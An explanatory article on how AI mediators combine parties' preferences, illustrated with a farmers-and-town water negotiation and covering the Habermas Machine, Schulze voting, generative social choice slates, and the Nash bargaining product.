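# How AI mediators combine preferences in negotiation, and how they can be manipulated

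## What an AI mediator does in a negotiation

An AI mediator helps people or groups reach an agreement but cannot impose one. It collects what each of them wants, proposes terms or a shared text, and in many designs also selects the version they are most likely to accept. Researchers have built such systems for two different jobs, which can be described in the same terms. In one, a few opponents bargain over things they can divide or exchange, such as a refund, an apology or a share of water. In the other, citizens with differing opinions look for a statement on a public question that they can endorse.

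A party is a person or group who must consent to the agreement, or whose preferences it should reflect. A party's preferences are what it wants and how much each thing matters to it relative to the others. Its walk-away value is what it gets if there is no agreement, and it has no reason to sign anything worth less. A trade-off is an exchange in which each party concedes on what matters less to it and gains on what matters more.

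### The water negotiation

In a hypothetical negotiation, farmers and a town have to divide a water quota and a maintenance fund. Each side spreads 100 points over the two issues. The farmers give water 60 points and the fund 40, while the town gives water 40 and the fund 60. Each side earns points in proportion to its share of an issue, so half the water is worth 30 points to the farmers and 20 to the town. If the talks fail, both get 0.

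| Deal | Farmers | Town | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both issues split in half | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Farmers take the water, town takes the fund | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| Farmers take the fund, town takes the water | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| Farmers take the water and half the fund, town takes the other half | 80 | 30 | 110 |

Splitting every issue in half looks fair, but it gives each side 10 points less than a deal in which each issue goes to whoever values it more. That deal produces the highest possible total, 120 points, so no deal can give both sides more than 60. Economists call such a deal Pareto optimal, meaning that nobody can do better unless somebody else does worse. Negotiators can easily miss this deal. If the farmers and the town settle the water before they discuss the fund, they will probably split each in half. In *Beyond Win-Win in Cyberspace* (2000), an article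 about a computer mediator sold by Thiessen's company, Thiessen and McMahon blame this habit of bargaining one issue at a time for the value that parties leave unclaimed.

Scoring a failed negotiation as zero is a simplification. If the farmers could drill a well worth 55 points to them without a deal, they would reject the even split, which gives them 50, but could still accept the trade, which gives them 60.

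Experimenters use the same kind of scoring with real people. Hale and Gratch (2026), in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, asked participants to play the seller in a quarrel over a basketball jersey, against a language model in the role of the buyer. Each participant divided 100 points among the refund, the two hostile reviews that the sides had posted, and the apologies. Party $a$'s score for a deal was

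$$U_a = \sum_i w_{i,a}\,\ell_{i,a}$$

where $w_{i,a}$ is the weight that the party puts on issue $i$, and $\ell_{i,a}$ is the level it reaches on that issue, from 0 for the worst result to 1 for the best. The buyer had 57 points on the refund and 16 on the removal of the seller's review. A partial refund counts as 0.5, so a buyer who got that and the removal, and nothing else, would score 28.5 + 16 = 44.5. Walking away scored zero here too.

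### Rankings and point scores

A ranking records only the order in which a party prefers the options, while a point score also records how strongly the party prefers them. Farmers who put 90 points on water and 10 on the fund would rank the four deals in the table the same way the 60/40 farmers do, although losing the water would hurt them far more.

The difference matters when someone has to combine the preferences. An aggregation rule is a fixed procedure for turning several parties' preferences into one outcome, such as counting votes in an election. In the water negotiation, rankings are enough to find the trade, since both sides rank it above the even split. Without the trade, the choice is between the even split and the last deal, in which the farmers get all the water and half the fund. Moving from the even split to that deal gains the farmers 30 points and loses the town 20, but rankings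 show only that one party prefers each option. With the same preferences, a rule that adds up points picks the lopsided deal, 110 to 100, while a rule that compares only the worse-off party's points picks the even split, 50 to 30.

Both kinds of point rule assume that one person's strength of feeling can be weighed directly against another's, which Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) call questionable in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* The farmers' 60 and the town's 60 count equally because each side had 100 points to hand out, even if only one side's livelihood is at stake. Point scores also reward people who overstate how much they like or dislike an option. A fixed budget stops a party from inflating everything at once, but the party can still move points from one issue to another. Rankings avoid comparing strength of feeling between people, but they don't record how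 strong each person's preferences are.

### Who proposes, who selects, who speaks and who imposes

Descriptions of AI in negotiation often run together four roles that carry different powers.

A mediator may propose that the farmers take the water and the town the fund, and either side may refuse. Mediators have long disagreed about how far they should go in suggesting solutions. Hale and Gratch report a common view that mediators should stay neutral and preserve the parties' self-determination, and they distinguish mediators who only help the parties communicate from "evaluative" ones who propose solutions. They place their own AI mediator nearer the evaluative end because it so often suggested trade-offs. It also had access to both sides' points. In the water case, a mediator with that access would easily find the good trade, which would not be obvious to either party.

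An aggregation rule selects an outcome from a set of options, based on the parties' preferences. Given the same preferences and options, it returns the same answer, apart from any random tie-break, and anyone who has the inputs can repeat the calculation. Some systems rely entirely on such a rule. In a combinatorial auction, where bidders compete for bundles of goods, the auctioneer asks every bidder for all their private valuations and computes the allocation in a single step. *Using utility graphs to search for Pareto-optimal outcomes* (2025) contrasts this with mediation, in which the mediator asks the parties a series of questions and gradually learns their preferences while it searches for a deal.

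An AI delegate states views, ranks options or bargains on behalf of one party. Such delegates predate language models. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) recounts that software agents of the late 1990s used concession formulas to calculate their next offer from the deadline and the opponent's behaviour, and that an annual competition later pitted such agents against one another. A delegate for the farmers has no duty to the town, whereas a mediator has a duty to both, so a system that did both jobs without disclosing it would have a conflict of interest.

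An arbitrator can impose an outcome, but an AI mediator, in the sense used here, cannot. If an arbitrator awards the town the water and the farmers the fund, each side gets 40 points and can challenge the result only through whatever appeal the rules allow.

One piece of software can fill more than one role. The Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind researchers built to write statements of common ground, drafts the statements and uses an aggregation rule to choose among them. Distinguishing these roles in any such system is still useful because a bad draft and a bad voting rule need different fixes.

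### The steps of an agreement

First the parties state their preferences, as points, as a ranking or in prose. They may state false ones to get a better deal. In Thiessen and McMahon's teaching example, a paper mill presents a two-month closure as a great sacrifice, though it has privately decided that it can use the down time. Honest statements can also mislead, because people's priorities shift. When Hale and Gratch asked participants for their preferences again after the dispute, the new order correlated only moderately with the old one (0.58, where 1 means the same order).

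Then somebody drafts proposals. When the goal is a shared text, each competing draft is called a candidate statement. The parties can choose only among the drafts they are given, so a narrow or slanted set decides much of the outcome before anyone votes.

Next, an aggregation rule, the parties' votes, or both in turn select a winner. In systems that write text, the winner is called the group statement, and a party's rating of it or vote for it is called an endorsement. The rule can wrongly favour whoever exaggerates most or participates under the most names.

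The parties then ratify the agreement by a final vote or consent, and it does not bind them until they do. The danger at this stage is that negotiators consent to a text they have misunderstood, or one that the people they represent would reject.

If a party refuses, the terms go back for revision. A late revision can undo a clause that another party relied on when it agreed.

In the water case, a mediator might first propose the even split. The farmers reply that they would give up fund money for more water, and the town that it would give up water for more fund money. The mediator redrafts the deal. Each side sees that the new draft is worth 60 to it, compared with 50 for the even split and 0 for no deal, and both sign. Real negotiations return to earlier steps more often than this, and Thiessen and McMahon warn that parties seldom finish one phase before they start the next.

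### From the single negotiating text to language models

Human mediators used this cycle of draft, criticism and redraft long before it was automated. In the single negotiating text, or one-text procedure, one drafter holds the only draft and everyone else criticizes it. In a training handout, *Overview of the One-Text Procedure*, the parties note how and why the current version is unacceptable, and the drafter then revises it. Simmons, in *A History of Roger Fisher's Single Negotiating Text*, credits the method to Fisher, a Harvard law professor who described it with William Ury in their 1981 book *Getting to Yes*. However, Wagner (1991), in *Processes for Impasse Resolution*, lists the procedure under the name of Sohn, whom Fisher and Ury quote, so the credit is not quite settled.

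Its most famous use came at Camp David in September 1978, when US President Jimmy Carter mediated between President Anwar Sadat of Egypt and Prime Minister Menachem Begin of Israel. Carter recalled in The Carter Center's *Camp David 25th Anniversary Forum* (2004) that after three days of shouting in face-to-face talks, he kept the two men apart for the next ten. According to the US State Department's *Draft Summary of Meetings*, the Americans gave the Israelis a draft framework on the afternoon of 10 September. The Israelis went through it with Carter until three in the morning, objecting and redrafting, and at half past ten that morning he took the revised paper to Sadat. Egyptian officials complained that it retreated from earlier American positions, and on the 12th they handed over written comments. The next day Carter spent nearly nine hours redrafting with one Israeli, Aharon Barak,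 and one Egyptian, Osama el-Baz, and resumed after dinner. The leaders signed the accords on the 17th.

Two of Barak's recollections at the Carter Center forum are directly relevant to AI mediators. Whatever the three drafters agreed remained conditional until each delegation approved it, which is ratification in the sense above. When the sides could not agree on specific wording, the drafters made it more and more abstract until both could accept it. Barak defends this as constructive ambiguity and says the negotiators knew what they were doing. A machine that searches for the most acceptable wording could produce the same vagueness without anyone having chosen it. Tessler and colleagues similarly worry that in very large groups, a system tuned for endorsement might produce short, bland statements with little content.

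Whoever drafts the text also has influence. The U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* on the summit quotes Carter describing his role as "mediator and active negotiator". Barak wondered aloud how much one can argue with a president of the United States. Oretskin, Teich and Wallenius examined the effect of the opening draft in two experiments, one in Helsinki and one in New Mexico, by biasing the text before the exercise began. They argue that the bias carries through to the final outcome to a considerable degree unless later steps compensate for it.

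Two sides can react differently to the same text. In the Harvard Law Review's tribute to Fisher (*In Memoriam*, which opens with Bordone, 2013), his colleague Danny Ertel recalls a memo the two of them sent to both sides in El Salvador's civil war. The memo first explained why the rebels could not accept the government's demands, then why the government could not accept the rebels' demands. The rebels read to the end and became interested in the alternative it proposed. The government stopped after the first part, and the advisers found it harder to get permission to enter the country.

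Later computer mediators owed much to Howard Raiffa, a decision theorist who treated the single text as something to improve step by step. Thiessen and McMahon's system, One Accord, depends on a form they credit to him, an outline of the agreement with blanks where the parties still disagree. In their example, an environmental agency and the paper mill share a form with seven open issues, including the type of scrubber, the length of the closure and the size of a subsidy. Each side tells the software in confidence how much it values the possible entries, comparing issues in pairs. The parties settle on a tentative deal, which everyone expects to be inefficient, and the program looks for a package that improves on it. By default it weights all parties equally, but they can agree beforehand on unequal weights.

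Other designs required even less input from the parties. *Nonlinear Negotiation Approaches for Complex-Network Optimization* (2019) uses a 2003 protocol to assign Wi-Fi channels. The mediator starts with a random contract, software agents vote to accept or reject it, and the mediator uses their votes to build the next contract. After a fixed number of rounds, the mediator declares a final agreement.

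All of this works only if someone has first turned the dispute into blanks, points or yes-or-no votes. Online platforms for large groups, such as Pol.is and Remesh, loosened this requirement. Participants write short statements and react to one another's, usually by voting, and software groups people with similar opinions and identifies points of consensus. The analysis still relies mainly on the votes, and Tessler and colleagues note that these tools have limited capacity to process what the contributions mean.

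Language models removed much of that restriction because they can take preferences in ordinary prose and draft terms in response. A farmer might write that the orchards will die with less than two thirds of the quota, but that the fund can wait a year. A split of 100 points can't express that threshold, because the scoring in the water negotiation gives half credit for half the water. A language model can propose terms that meet the threshold and revise them when the town objects.

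The drawback is that the rest of the procedure now relies on a model's interpretation of the farmer's preferences. Tessler and colleagues point to evidence that language models may predict preferences less accurately for people who write most naturally in non-standard English or in another language. One remedy they suggest is to show participants the system's predictions and let them correct mistakes, a step that someone who typed in 60 and 40 would have little need for.

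## Writing and choosing a shared text

The best-documented system for turning written opinions into a shared text is the Habermas Machine. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, named it after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher who proposed that rational people will agree if they deliberate under ideal conditions. They call it a "caucus mediator", meaning that it consults each party privately before it proposes anything to all of them, and the participants never talk to one another.

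### One round of the Habermas Machine

A group of about five people receives a question about British public policy, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each person has five minutes to write a paragraph stating a position, usually with some reasons. The paragraphs average 65 words. The system uses them to produce several candidate statements. The participants rate how strongly they endorse each statement and how good its argument is, and then rank the statements. An aggregation rule combines the rankings to select the winning statement.

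Each participant then writes a private critique of the winner. The system uses the critiques, the original opinions and the first winner to write revised statements. The group ranks these, and the system picks a second winner using the same rule. Finally, everyone chooses between the first and second winners. A round takes about 15 minutes.

The system chooses each statement it shows participants through a simulated election. It first writes 16 drafts. A preference predictor, a model that estimates how much a given person would like a given text, then ranks the drafts for each participant, using that person's opinion and, later, their critique. The system combines these predicted rankings and shows the group only the winning draft. To offer four statements, it would write 64 drafts.

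This makes it hard to correct the predictor when it wrongly ranks a good draft low, because the participants never find out. They can still vote down a weak draft that it wrongly ranks first. The choice can also be narrow from the start. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge in their 2026 paper that the system did nothing to make the drafts diverse beyond preventing exact duplicates.

### Training the writer and the predictor

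Both models started as versions of Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model from 2022. The drafting model has 70 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and the predictor has 1.4 billion. The researchers recruited people to go through the procedure with early versions of the system and used their reactions as training data. In all, 2,473 people in 578 groups discussed 1,630 questions.

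The researchers took the statements that participants had rated as high in quality and paired each with the opinions and critiques it was based on. They then trained the writing model to produce similar statements from opinions and critiques.

The predictor learned from the rankings. Someone who ranks A over B over C has made three choices: A over B, A over C and B over C. The researchers fitted these choices with the Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula that gives each text a score $r$ and sets the probability that a person prefers text $x$ to text $y$ at

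$$P(x \succ y) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x) - r(y))}}$$

Two texts with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen, and a one-point lead raises the higher-scoring text's chance to 73%. Training adjusts the predictor's scores to make people's actual choices as likely as possible. Because the predictor also takes the person's written opinion as input, the same draft gets a different score for each participant. Sorting the 16 scores for a participant gives their predicted ranking.

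With this specialised training, the small predictor did better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger and newer Google model that the researchers had given instructions but no extra training. General-purpose models have improved a great deal since, so this may no longer be true.

### The 2022 predecessor and its welfare functions

An earlier version of the system combined scores instead of rankings. Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, also generated 16 drafts and predicted how much each participant would agree with each one. They then applied a social welfare function, a formula that turns individual scores into one score for the group:

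$$W_\alpha = \left(\frac{u_1^{1-\alpha} + u_2^{1-\alpha} + \dots + u_n^{1-\alpha}}{n}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

Here $u_i$ is the predicted score of person $i$, $n$ is the number of people, and $\alpha$ sets how much the formula penalises inequality. When $\alpha = 0$, the formula gives the plain average, which economists call utilitarian. As $\alpha$ grows, low scores count for more, until only the lowest one matters. This extreme is called Rawlsian, after the philosopher John Rawls, who argued for judging arrangements by how the worst-off person fares. When $\alpha = 1$, a separate formula takes the $n$th root of the product of the scores.

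These two extremes are the point rules from the water negotiation. The first picked the lopsided deal (80 points for the farmers, 30 for the town), and the second picked the even split. The version that multiplies the points also picks the even split, but scores it only slightly higher, at 50 to the lopsided deal's 49.

The researchers compared the three formulas with real participants and found no reliable difference in either the average rating or the lowest one. They point out that statements chosen for the highest average had already raised the lowest rating. The 16 drafts, all from one model, may also have been too similar for the formulas to select different ones.

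Participants rated both the machine-written statements and the opinions that others in their group had written, and they preferred the best statement to the best opinion in 65% of comparisons. This was an easy test, because people had not written their opinions to find common ground. On questions that split a group, at least one machine-written statement won everyone's agreement 41% of the time.

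Bakker and colleagues also tested whether the statements reflected the particular group or were just generally agreeable. Without telling the participants, they generated some statements from only three or four of the five opinions. People whose opinions were left out agreed with the resulting statement less, by about half a point on a seven-point scale, but rated its quality about the same. The difference in agreement is small, possibly because people who were left out often held the same opinion as someone who was included.

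The Habermas Machine kept most of this design but combined rankings instead of scores.

### A vote among nine representatives

Suppose nine representatives rank three drafts of an agreement.

| Number of representatives | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | A | B | C |
| 4 | B | A | C |
| 2 | C | A | B |

If only first choices counted, B would win with four. The Habermas Machine instead uses the Schulze method, which compares the drafts in pairs. Three representatives in the first row and two in the last prefer A to B, so A beats B by 5 to 4. A also beats C by 7 to 2. This makes A the Condorcet winner, the draft that beats every other draft head to head. When there is a Condorcet winner, the Schulze method elects only that draft, as *Axiomatic Tools for Separating Electoral Control Types, with Applications to Concrete Systems* (2026) confirms, so A wins.

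Sometimes no draft beats every other draft in a head-to-head vote. For example, among nine representatives, four might rank the drafts A, B, C, three might rank them B, C, A, and two might rank them C, A, B. A then beats B by 6 to 3, B beats C by 7 to 2, and C beats A by 5 to 4, so the majorities form a cycle.

The Schulze method resolves cycles by also counting indirect wins. A path from one draft to another is a chain of head-to-head wins, such as B beats C and C beats A. The strength of a path is the size of the smallest majority along it, or its "weakest link", as *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) puts it. Write $N[x,y]$ for the number of voters who prefer $x$ to $y$. The strength of the strongest path from $x$ to $y$ is then

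$$P[x,y] = \max_{\text{paths from } x \text{ to } y}\;\; \min_{\text{steps } c \to d \text{ on the path}} N[c,d]$$

and it is zero if there is no path. Draft $x$ finishes ahead of draft $y$ if $P[x,y]$ is greater than $P[y,x]$.

| Pair | Strongest path forward | Strongest path back | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A→B: 6 | B→C→A: the smaller of 7 and 5, so 5 | A |
| A and C | A→B→C: the smaller of 6 and 7, so 6 | C→A: 5 | A |
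| B and C | B→C: 7 | C→A→B: the smaller of 5 and 6, so 5 | B |

A wins again, although five of the nine representatives prefer C to A. When three drafts form a cycle, the method in effect discards the narrowest majority.

The designers of the Habermas Machine wanted a voting rule that is independent of clones, which means that near-identical options do not split the vote. Suppose someone adds a paraphrase of B to the first ballot, and B's four supporters divide evenly between the two versions. In a count of first choices, the paraphrase would change the winner from B to A, because each version of B would get two votes and A would get three. Under the Schulze method, A wins with or without the paraphrase. This matters because the system generates 16 drafts with one model, and many of them are likely to be rewordings of each other.

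Schulze (2018) proves in *The Schulze Method of Voting* that his method has this property. Organisations used the method long before anyone applied it to language models. The Debian software project adopted it in 2003, the Wikimedia Foundation later used it to elect its board, and by Schulze's count more than 200 organisations use it today.

### The 2024 experiments

The Habermas Machine experiments involved 5,734 adults in the United Kingdom, most of them recruited online. Participants worked in small groups, so the results do not show how the system would perform with large groups.

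To compare the machine with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and picked one member of each at random to mediate. The mediators received training and could earn a bonus for each statement that their group liked best. The other members then saw one statement from the mediator and one from the machine, and preferred the machine's 56% of the time. The machine's statements were longer, at 126 words against 105, and length affected the ratings, but people still endorsed them more when the researchers controlled for length. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but saw no difference in how fairly the two kinds of statement summarised the opinions or in whether they included the minority's view.

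A margin of 56 to 44 over briefly trained amateurs is modest, and professional mediators might have done better. Tessler and colleagues think the system's main value lies in its speed, fairness and scalability rather than this margin. It wrote its statements in seconds, while the human mediators needed several minutes.

The critiques improved the text. In three separate sets of groups, participants preferred the revised winner to the original 64% to 68% of the time. To check whether they preferred it simply because they had put work into it, the researchers tested 245 more people. Everyone wrote critiques, but the system produced some of the revised statements without access to the critiques. Participants ranked the statements that used the critiques higher.

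#### Whether people came closer together

The researchers measured agreement within each group by subtracting the smaller side's percentage from the larger side's. A group that splits four to one scores 60, and one that splits three to two scores 20. After deliberation, the score rose by six to nine points on average. In the first set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. The score did not change among 372 people who only read and rated each other's opinions, so exposure to other views does not explain the effect.

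The AI may not explain why opinions converged, since they converged to a similar degree when a human mediator's statement beat the machine's. The researchers had not planned this analysis, but it suggests that private consultation followed by a common text may bring people together no matter who writes the text. Most people did not notice any shift in their own views, and in 60% of rounds they reported no change.

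#### How much weight the minority got

To find out whose views the group statements reflected, the researchers used a model that converts each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have similar numbers. For each question, they drew a line from a plain "disagree" statement to a plain "agree" statement and located every opinion and group statement along it. They treated each group statement as a weighted average of the majority's and minority's positions. If the majority stood at 1 and the minority at 0, a statement at 0.71 would give the minority a weight of 0.29.

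The minority made up 29% of a group on average, and its weight in the first statements was also 0.29. After the critiques, its weight rose to 0.36, probably because the first statement suited the majority and left the minority with more to criticise. The measure is rough, because a text's position on the line correlated only moderately with the stance its author had reported (0.64, where 1 is a perfect match).

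The minority gained influence over the text even though participants' own opinions tended to shift toward the majority. The majority grew in 29% to 32% of rounds, while the minority grew in 20% to 26%.

The researchers repeated the exercise with 200 people chosen to mirror the UK population, who discussed the same nine questions in three weekly sessions. They found some evidence that views moved in a common direction on five of the questions. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for easier entry for asylum seekers rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit did not move. The researchers looked for signs that a slant in the machine's statements had caused the shifts and found none.

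#### Which part of the system did the work

The researchers also ran ablations, tests that remove one component at a time to see how much worse the system gets. Tessler and colleagues wrote in 2026 that these tests showed the simulated election contributed most to the endorsement of the final statements. Their term "simulated election" covers both the preference predictor and the aggregation rule, so the result doesn't show how much the Schulze method matters on its own.

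In Bakker and colleagues' 2022 system, adding the selection step to a trained writer raised agreement, but by less than a third as much as replacing an untrained writer with a trained one. That system used average scores and a different predictor, so the 2022 and 2024 findings could both be right. Still, the case for giving the election most of the credit is weaker than the 2024 system alone suggests.

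The Habermas Machine does not check facts or keep a discussion on topic, and ill-informed opinions may produce an ill-informed statement. When a statement is highly endorsed, some participants may agree with it while others accept it as a fair account of where the group disagrees. Some critics, discussed later, reject consensus as a goal. Participants must also do the writing, ranking and criticising themselves, work that a later system called Habermolt gives to AI delegates.

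Tessler and colleagues suggest working in layers to go beyond small groups. A thousand residents could sit at 100 virtual tables of ten. The system would find a statement for each table, then one for each cluster of ten tables, and finally one for everybody. Residents could inspect the text at each level to see more easily where a view was left out.

### Several statements instead of one

On a question like abortion, a statement that everyone could endorse might say very little. In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) therefore aim for a slate, a short list of statements that may contradict one another. Each statement should represent an equal share of the participants, so with nine participants and a slate of three, each would represent three people.

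Their method relies on two kinds of question, or query, that an algorithm puts to a language model. A discriminative query gives the model a person and a statement and asks how well the statement captures that person's view, which is the same job the preference predictor does in the Habermas Machine. A generative query asks the model for a new statement. It specifies a set of people $S$ and a number $r$, and the ideal answer is

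$$\text{Gen}(S, r) = \arg\max_{\alpha}\; \big(\text{the } r\text{th highest score that anyone in } S \text{ gives } \alpha\big)$$

where $\alpha$ ranges over every statement that anyone could write on the topic. If $r$ is 1, the answer only has to please one person. If $r$ equals the size of $S$, it has to be as acceptable as possible to the person who likes it least.

For the nine representatives, the algorithm would start with $r = 3$ and find the statement whose third-strongest supporter likes it as much as possible. It would add that statement to the slate, set aside its three strongest supporters, and repeat the process with the remaining six people, then with the last three.

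#### Balanced justified representation

The resulting slate provably satisfies a condition called balanced justified representation. The condition requires assigning people to statements so that every statement gets an equal share of the people, give or take one. It also requires that no group large enough to deserve its own statement has a valid complaint. When $n$ people share $k$ statements, a group is large enough if it has at least $n/k$ members. It has a valid complaint if there is a single statement that all its members would score at or above a certain level, but each of them has been assigned a statement that they score below that level.

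This permits a slate that represents one person badly, as the first nine-person ballot shows. Suppose the slate consists of A, B and C, and each representative gives the top score to their first choice. A goes to its three supporters and B to three of its four. C goes to its two supporters and to B's fourth supporter, who ranks it last. The slate still passes, because a valid complaint needs three people. A slate with neither B nor anything its supporters like as much would fail, because all four of them could complain together.

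#### What the guarantee assumes

The proof covers every possible statement, including ones nobody has thought of, but it relies on the strong assumption that the model answers both kinds of query perfectly.

Fish and colleagues tested how close GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, came to this ideal. Its predictions of how people would rate statements on a seven-point scale were off by 0.93 points on average. When two real ratings differed, its predictions put them in the right order 87% of the time. The generative query was harder, and a single request did not work well because the model struggled to pick out a group of people who could agree. The researchers instead used a clustering algorithm to form the groups, and the model then wrote a statement for each one. Nobody can measure how far these statements fall short of the ideal, because that would require searching every possible statement.

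Query length is another problem, because the model has to read something about every person in $S$ and can only take in a limited amount of text. If each generative query may cover at most an eighth of the participants, the number of queries needed in the worst case provably grows exponentially with the number of participants. The worst case is an unusual population in which almost any set of people has a statement that appeals to them and to no one else. If real opinions are more orderly, random samples are enough. The required sample size does not depend on how many people take part, but it grows with the fourth power of the number of statements. For a slate of five, that factor alone is 625, so sampling helps with a national consultation but not with a pilot of 100 people.

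#### The abortion pilot

In August 2024 the team asked 100 US residents for their views on abortion and used the answers to write a slate of five statements. Three supported abortion rights, one opposed them, and one expressed discomfort with abortion but wanted it to remain legal in cases of special hardship. A new sample of 100 people then rated the statements. The team assigned 20 people to each statement, and 84 of the 100 said that their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", while only one rated it below "well".

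These figures somewhat overstate the method's performance, because the researchers made the assignment after seeing the ratings and chose the one with the highest average. They also tried a much simpler approach, giving GPT-4o all the answers and asking for five statements. On the same test, 78 people were excellently or exceptionally represented and three were represented less than "well". The algorithm did better, but most of the success seems to come from having five statements and a capable model.

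The researchers also looked for valid complaints, which would need at least 20 people, by challenging each slate with the statements on the other. The largest group with a complaint about the algorithm's slate had five people, and the largest for the simple slate had nine, so neither slate failed. A statement that nobody wrote might still have revealed a violation.

#### Allowing for an imperfect model

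A sequel, *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025), drops the assumption of perfect answers. Predictions can be off by up to a fixed amount, and generated statements can fall short of the best possible ones in how many people support them, how much those people like them, and how well they use the permitted length. The guarantee weakens gradually as these errors grow, so a group must be larger, or more dissatisfied, before the method is guaranteed to prevent its complaint.

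This is more realistic, but the limit on error has to hold for every person and every statement. An average error of 0.93 does not establish such a limit, because a model can be accurate on average and still make large errors for a few people.

The sequel also replaces the fixed number of statements with a word budget, which the algorithm can divide freely. If nine people in ten hold one opinion and the tenth holds the opposite, a slate with one short statement for each side would make them look evenly matched. The new condition gives the majority nine tenths of the words. A working version called PROSE needs only ordinary text from each person. In tests on drug reviews and an online discussion about improving a city, it beat four simpler methods on both satisfaction and proportionality.

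### Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders

Most of this evidence comes from people with little at stake. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt during a war, made from April to July 2024 with the Alliance for Middle East Peace, a network of civil society organisations, and more than 100 of its peacebuilders. The researchers treated Israeli Jews, Palestinian citizens of Israel, and Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza as three sides, which first held their own dialogues and then a joint one.

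In each dialogue, participants wrote anonymous answers to questions on Remesh, the online platform for large groups, and voted on each other's answers. Nobody could vote on everything, so software estimated the missing votes. The team then looked for answers that had support across the divides. One of their measures was max-min agreement, the level of support on the side that supports a statement least. Under this measure, a side can't win just by having more participants. If 90 of 100 people on one side and 5 of 20 on the other agree with a statement, it has 79% support overall but scores only 25%.

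A language model from OpenAI's GPT-4 series condensed the selected answers into clear statements, keeping the participants' own phrases where it could. Its job was more limited than that of the Habermas Machine, which composes new compromises. Native speakers compared its output with the original answers, and representatives of every side reviewed the statements before the final vote. Participants judged every statement themselves in that vote, without software estimates. The team considered this step essential because both the model and the human experts could have introduced bias earlier.

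The joint dialogue produced five demands to world leaders, each with at least 90% support on every side. When the participants ranked the demands, an immediate ceasefire with the release of all hostages came first by a wide margin. The order of the other four depended on the counting rule. The call to recognise both sides' trauma came second when the team repeatedly eliminated the demand with the fewest first choices, but last when they gave each demand points for its position in each participant's ranking. Both rules gave the three sides equal weight.

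Some of the progress came from discussion between people. Israeli participants had said they would not accept the other side justifying the attack of 7 October 2023. When a small group of Israeli and Palestinian facilitators and stakeholders reviewed this, some worried that it would rule out any discussion of why the attack happened. The group agreed that justifying the attack meant calling it morally right, and that explaining its causes was allowed.

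The study has no comparison group, so it cannot show whether the AI affected the outcome. The authors say the model took a few hours to do a kind of drafting that can take months in politically sensitive work. The participants had also chosen to work for peace, and the authors warn against treating their views as those of Israelis and Palestinians in general.

The wording risks becoming vague here too, as it did at Camp David. Konya and colleagues note that people from opposing sides agree more easily on vague statements than on specific ones. In a second set of five statements, addressed to residents of the region, the right of both peoples to self-determination had at least 96% support on every side. The demand to end the occupation and the expansion of settlements scored lowest, at 84%.

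## Helping parties trade concessions

A mediator helping farmers and a town divide a quota has to find a good trade-off, not just a sentence both sides can endorse. To do this, it has to know how much of one thing each side would give up for another.

### From weights to better terms

The mediator asks each side how much each issue matters, uses the weighted sum introduced earlier to estimate what possible deals are worth to each side, and searches for a deal that both would score higher than the current offer. In the water negotiation, a tenth of the water is worth 6 points to the farmers and 4 to the town, while a tenth of the fund is worth 4 to the farmers and 6 to the town. From an even split, the mediator can propose that the town give up a tenth of the water in exchange for a tenth of the fund. Each side would gain 6 points and lose 4. After five such swaps, the farmers have all the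 water, the town has the whole fund, and both have 60 points instead of 50.

Other rates of exchange would also leave both sides better off than the even split. If the farmers paid only 7% of the fund for each tenth of the water, they would gain 3.2 points per swap and the town would gain 0.2. After five swaps, the farmers would have 66 points and the town 51, and no further change could help one without hurting the other. A mediator that looks only for mutual improvement could stop at either deal, so whoever sets the rate decides who gets most of the benefit.

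The weighted sum is also inaccurate when the value of one issue depends on what happens to another, as when the farmers can use extra water only after the fund has repaired their pumps. The mediator then has to compare whole packages, and ten clauses with two versions each make 1,024 of them. According to *Using utility graphs to search for Pareto-optimal outcomes*, parties to such complex negotiations almost always need a mediator to find jointly profitable terms.

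### The Nash product

The Nash product, which takes its name from the mathematician John Nash, is one way to choose among deals that benefit both sides. It multiplies each side's gain over its walk-away value:

$$N = (U_F - d_F)\,(U_T - d_T)$$

Here $U_F$ and $U_T$ are the farmers' and the town's scores for a deal, and $d_F$ and $d_T$ are their walk-away values. The mediator discards any deal that leaves a side below its walk-away value and picks the remaining deal with the highest product. The last column of the table assumes the farmers can drill the 55-point well mentioned earlier.

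| Deal | Farmers | Town | Nash product | Nash product if the farmers have a well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both issues split in half | 50 | 50 | 2,500 | ruled out |
| Farmers take the water, town takes the fund | 60 | 60 | 3,600 | 300 |
| Farmers take the fund, town takes the water | 40 | 40 | 1,600 | ruled out |
| Farmers take the water and half the fund, town takes the other half | 80 | 30 | 2,400 | 750 |

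Without the well, the 60/60 deal beats every other deal, including those not in the table. No division gives the two sides more than 120 points in total, and two numbers that add up to 120 have the largest product when both are 60.

The Nash product has an advantage over adding up points because it doesn't require anyone to compare how strongly the farmers and the town feel. Suppose the farmers had 200 points to hand out instead of 100. Their scores would double, and so would every product in the fourth column, so the same deal would win. But a rule that adds up points would switch to the lopsided deal, which would total 190 against 180 for the trade.

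The result depends heavily on the walk-away values. With the well, the best possible division gives the farmers all the water and about 44% of the fund, leaving them with 77.5 points and the town with 33.75. The town's needs haven't changed, but it gets much less because the farmers can manage without a deal. This also gives the farmers a reason to claim a well they don't have.

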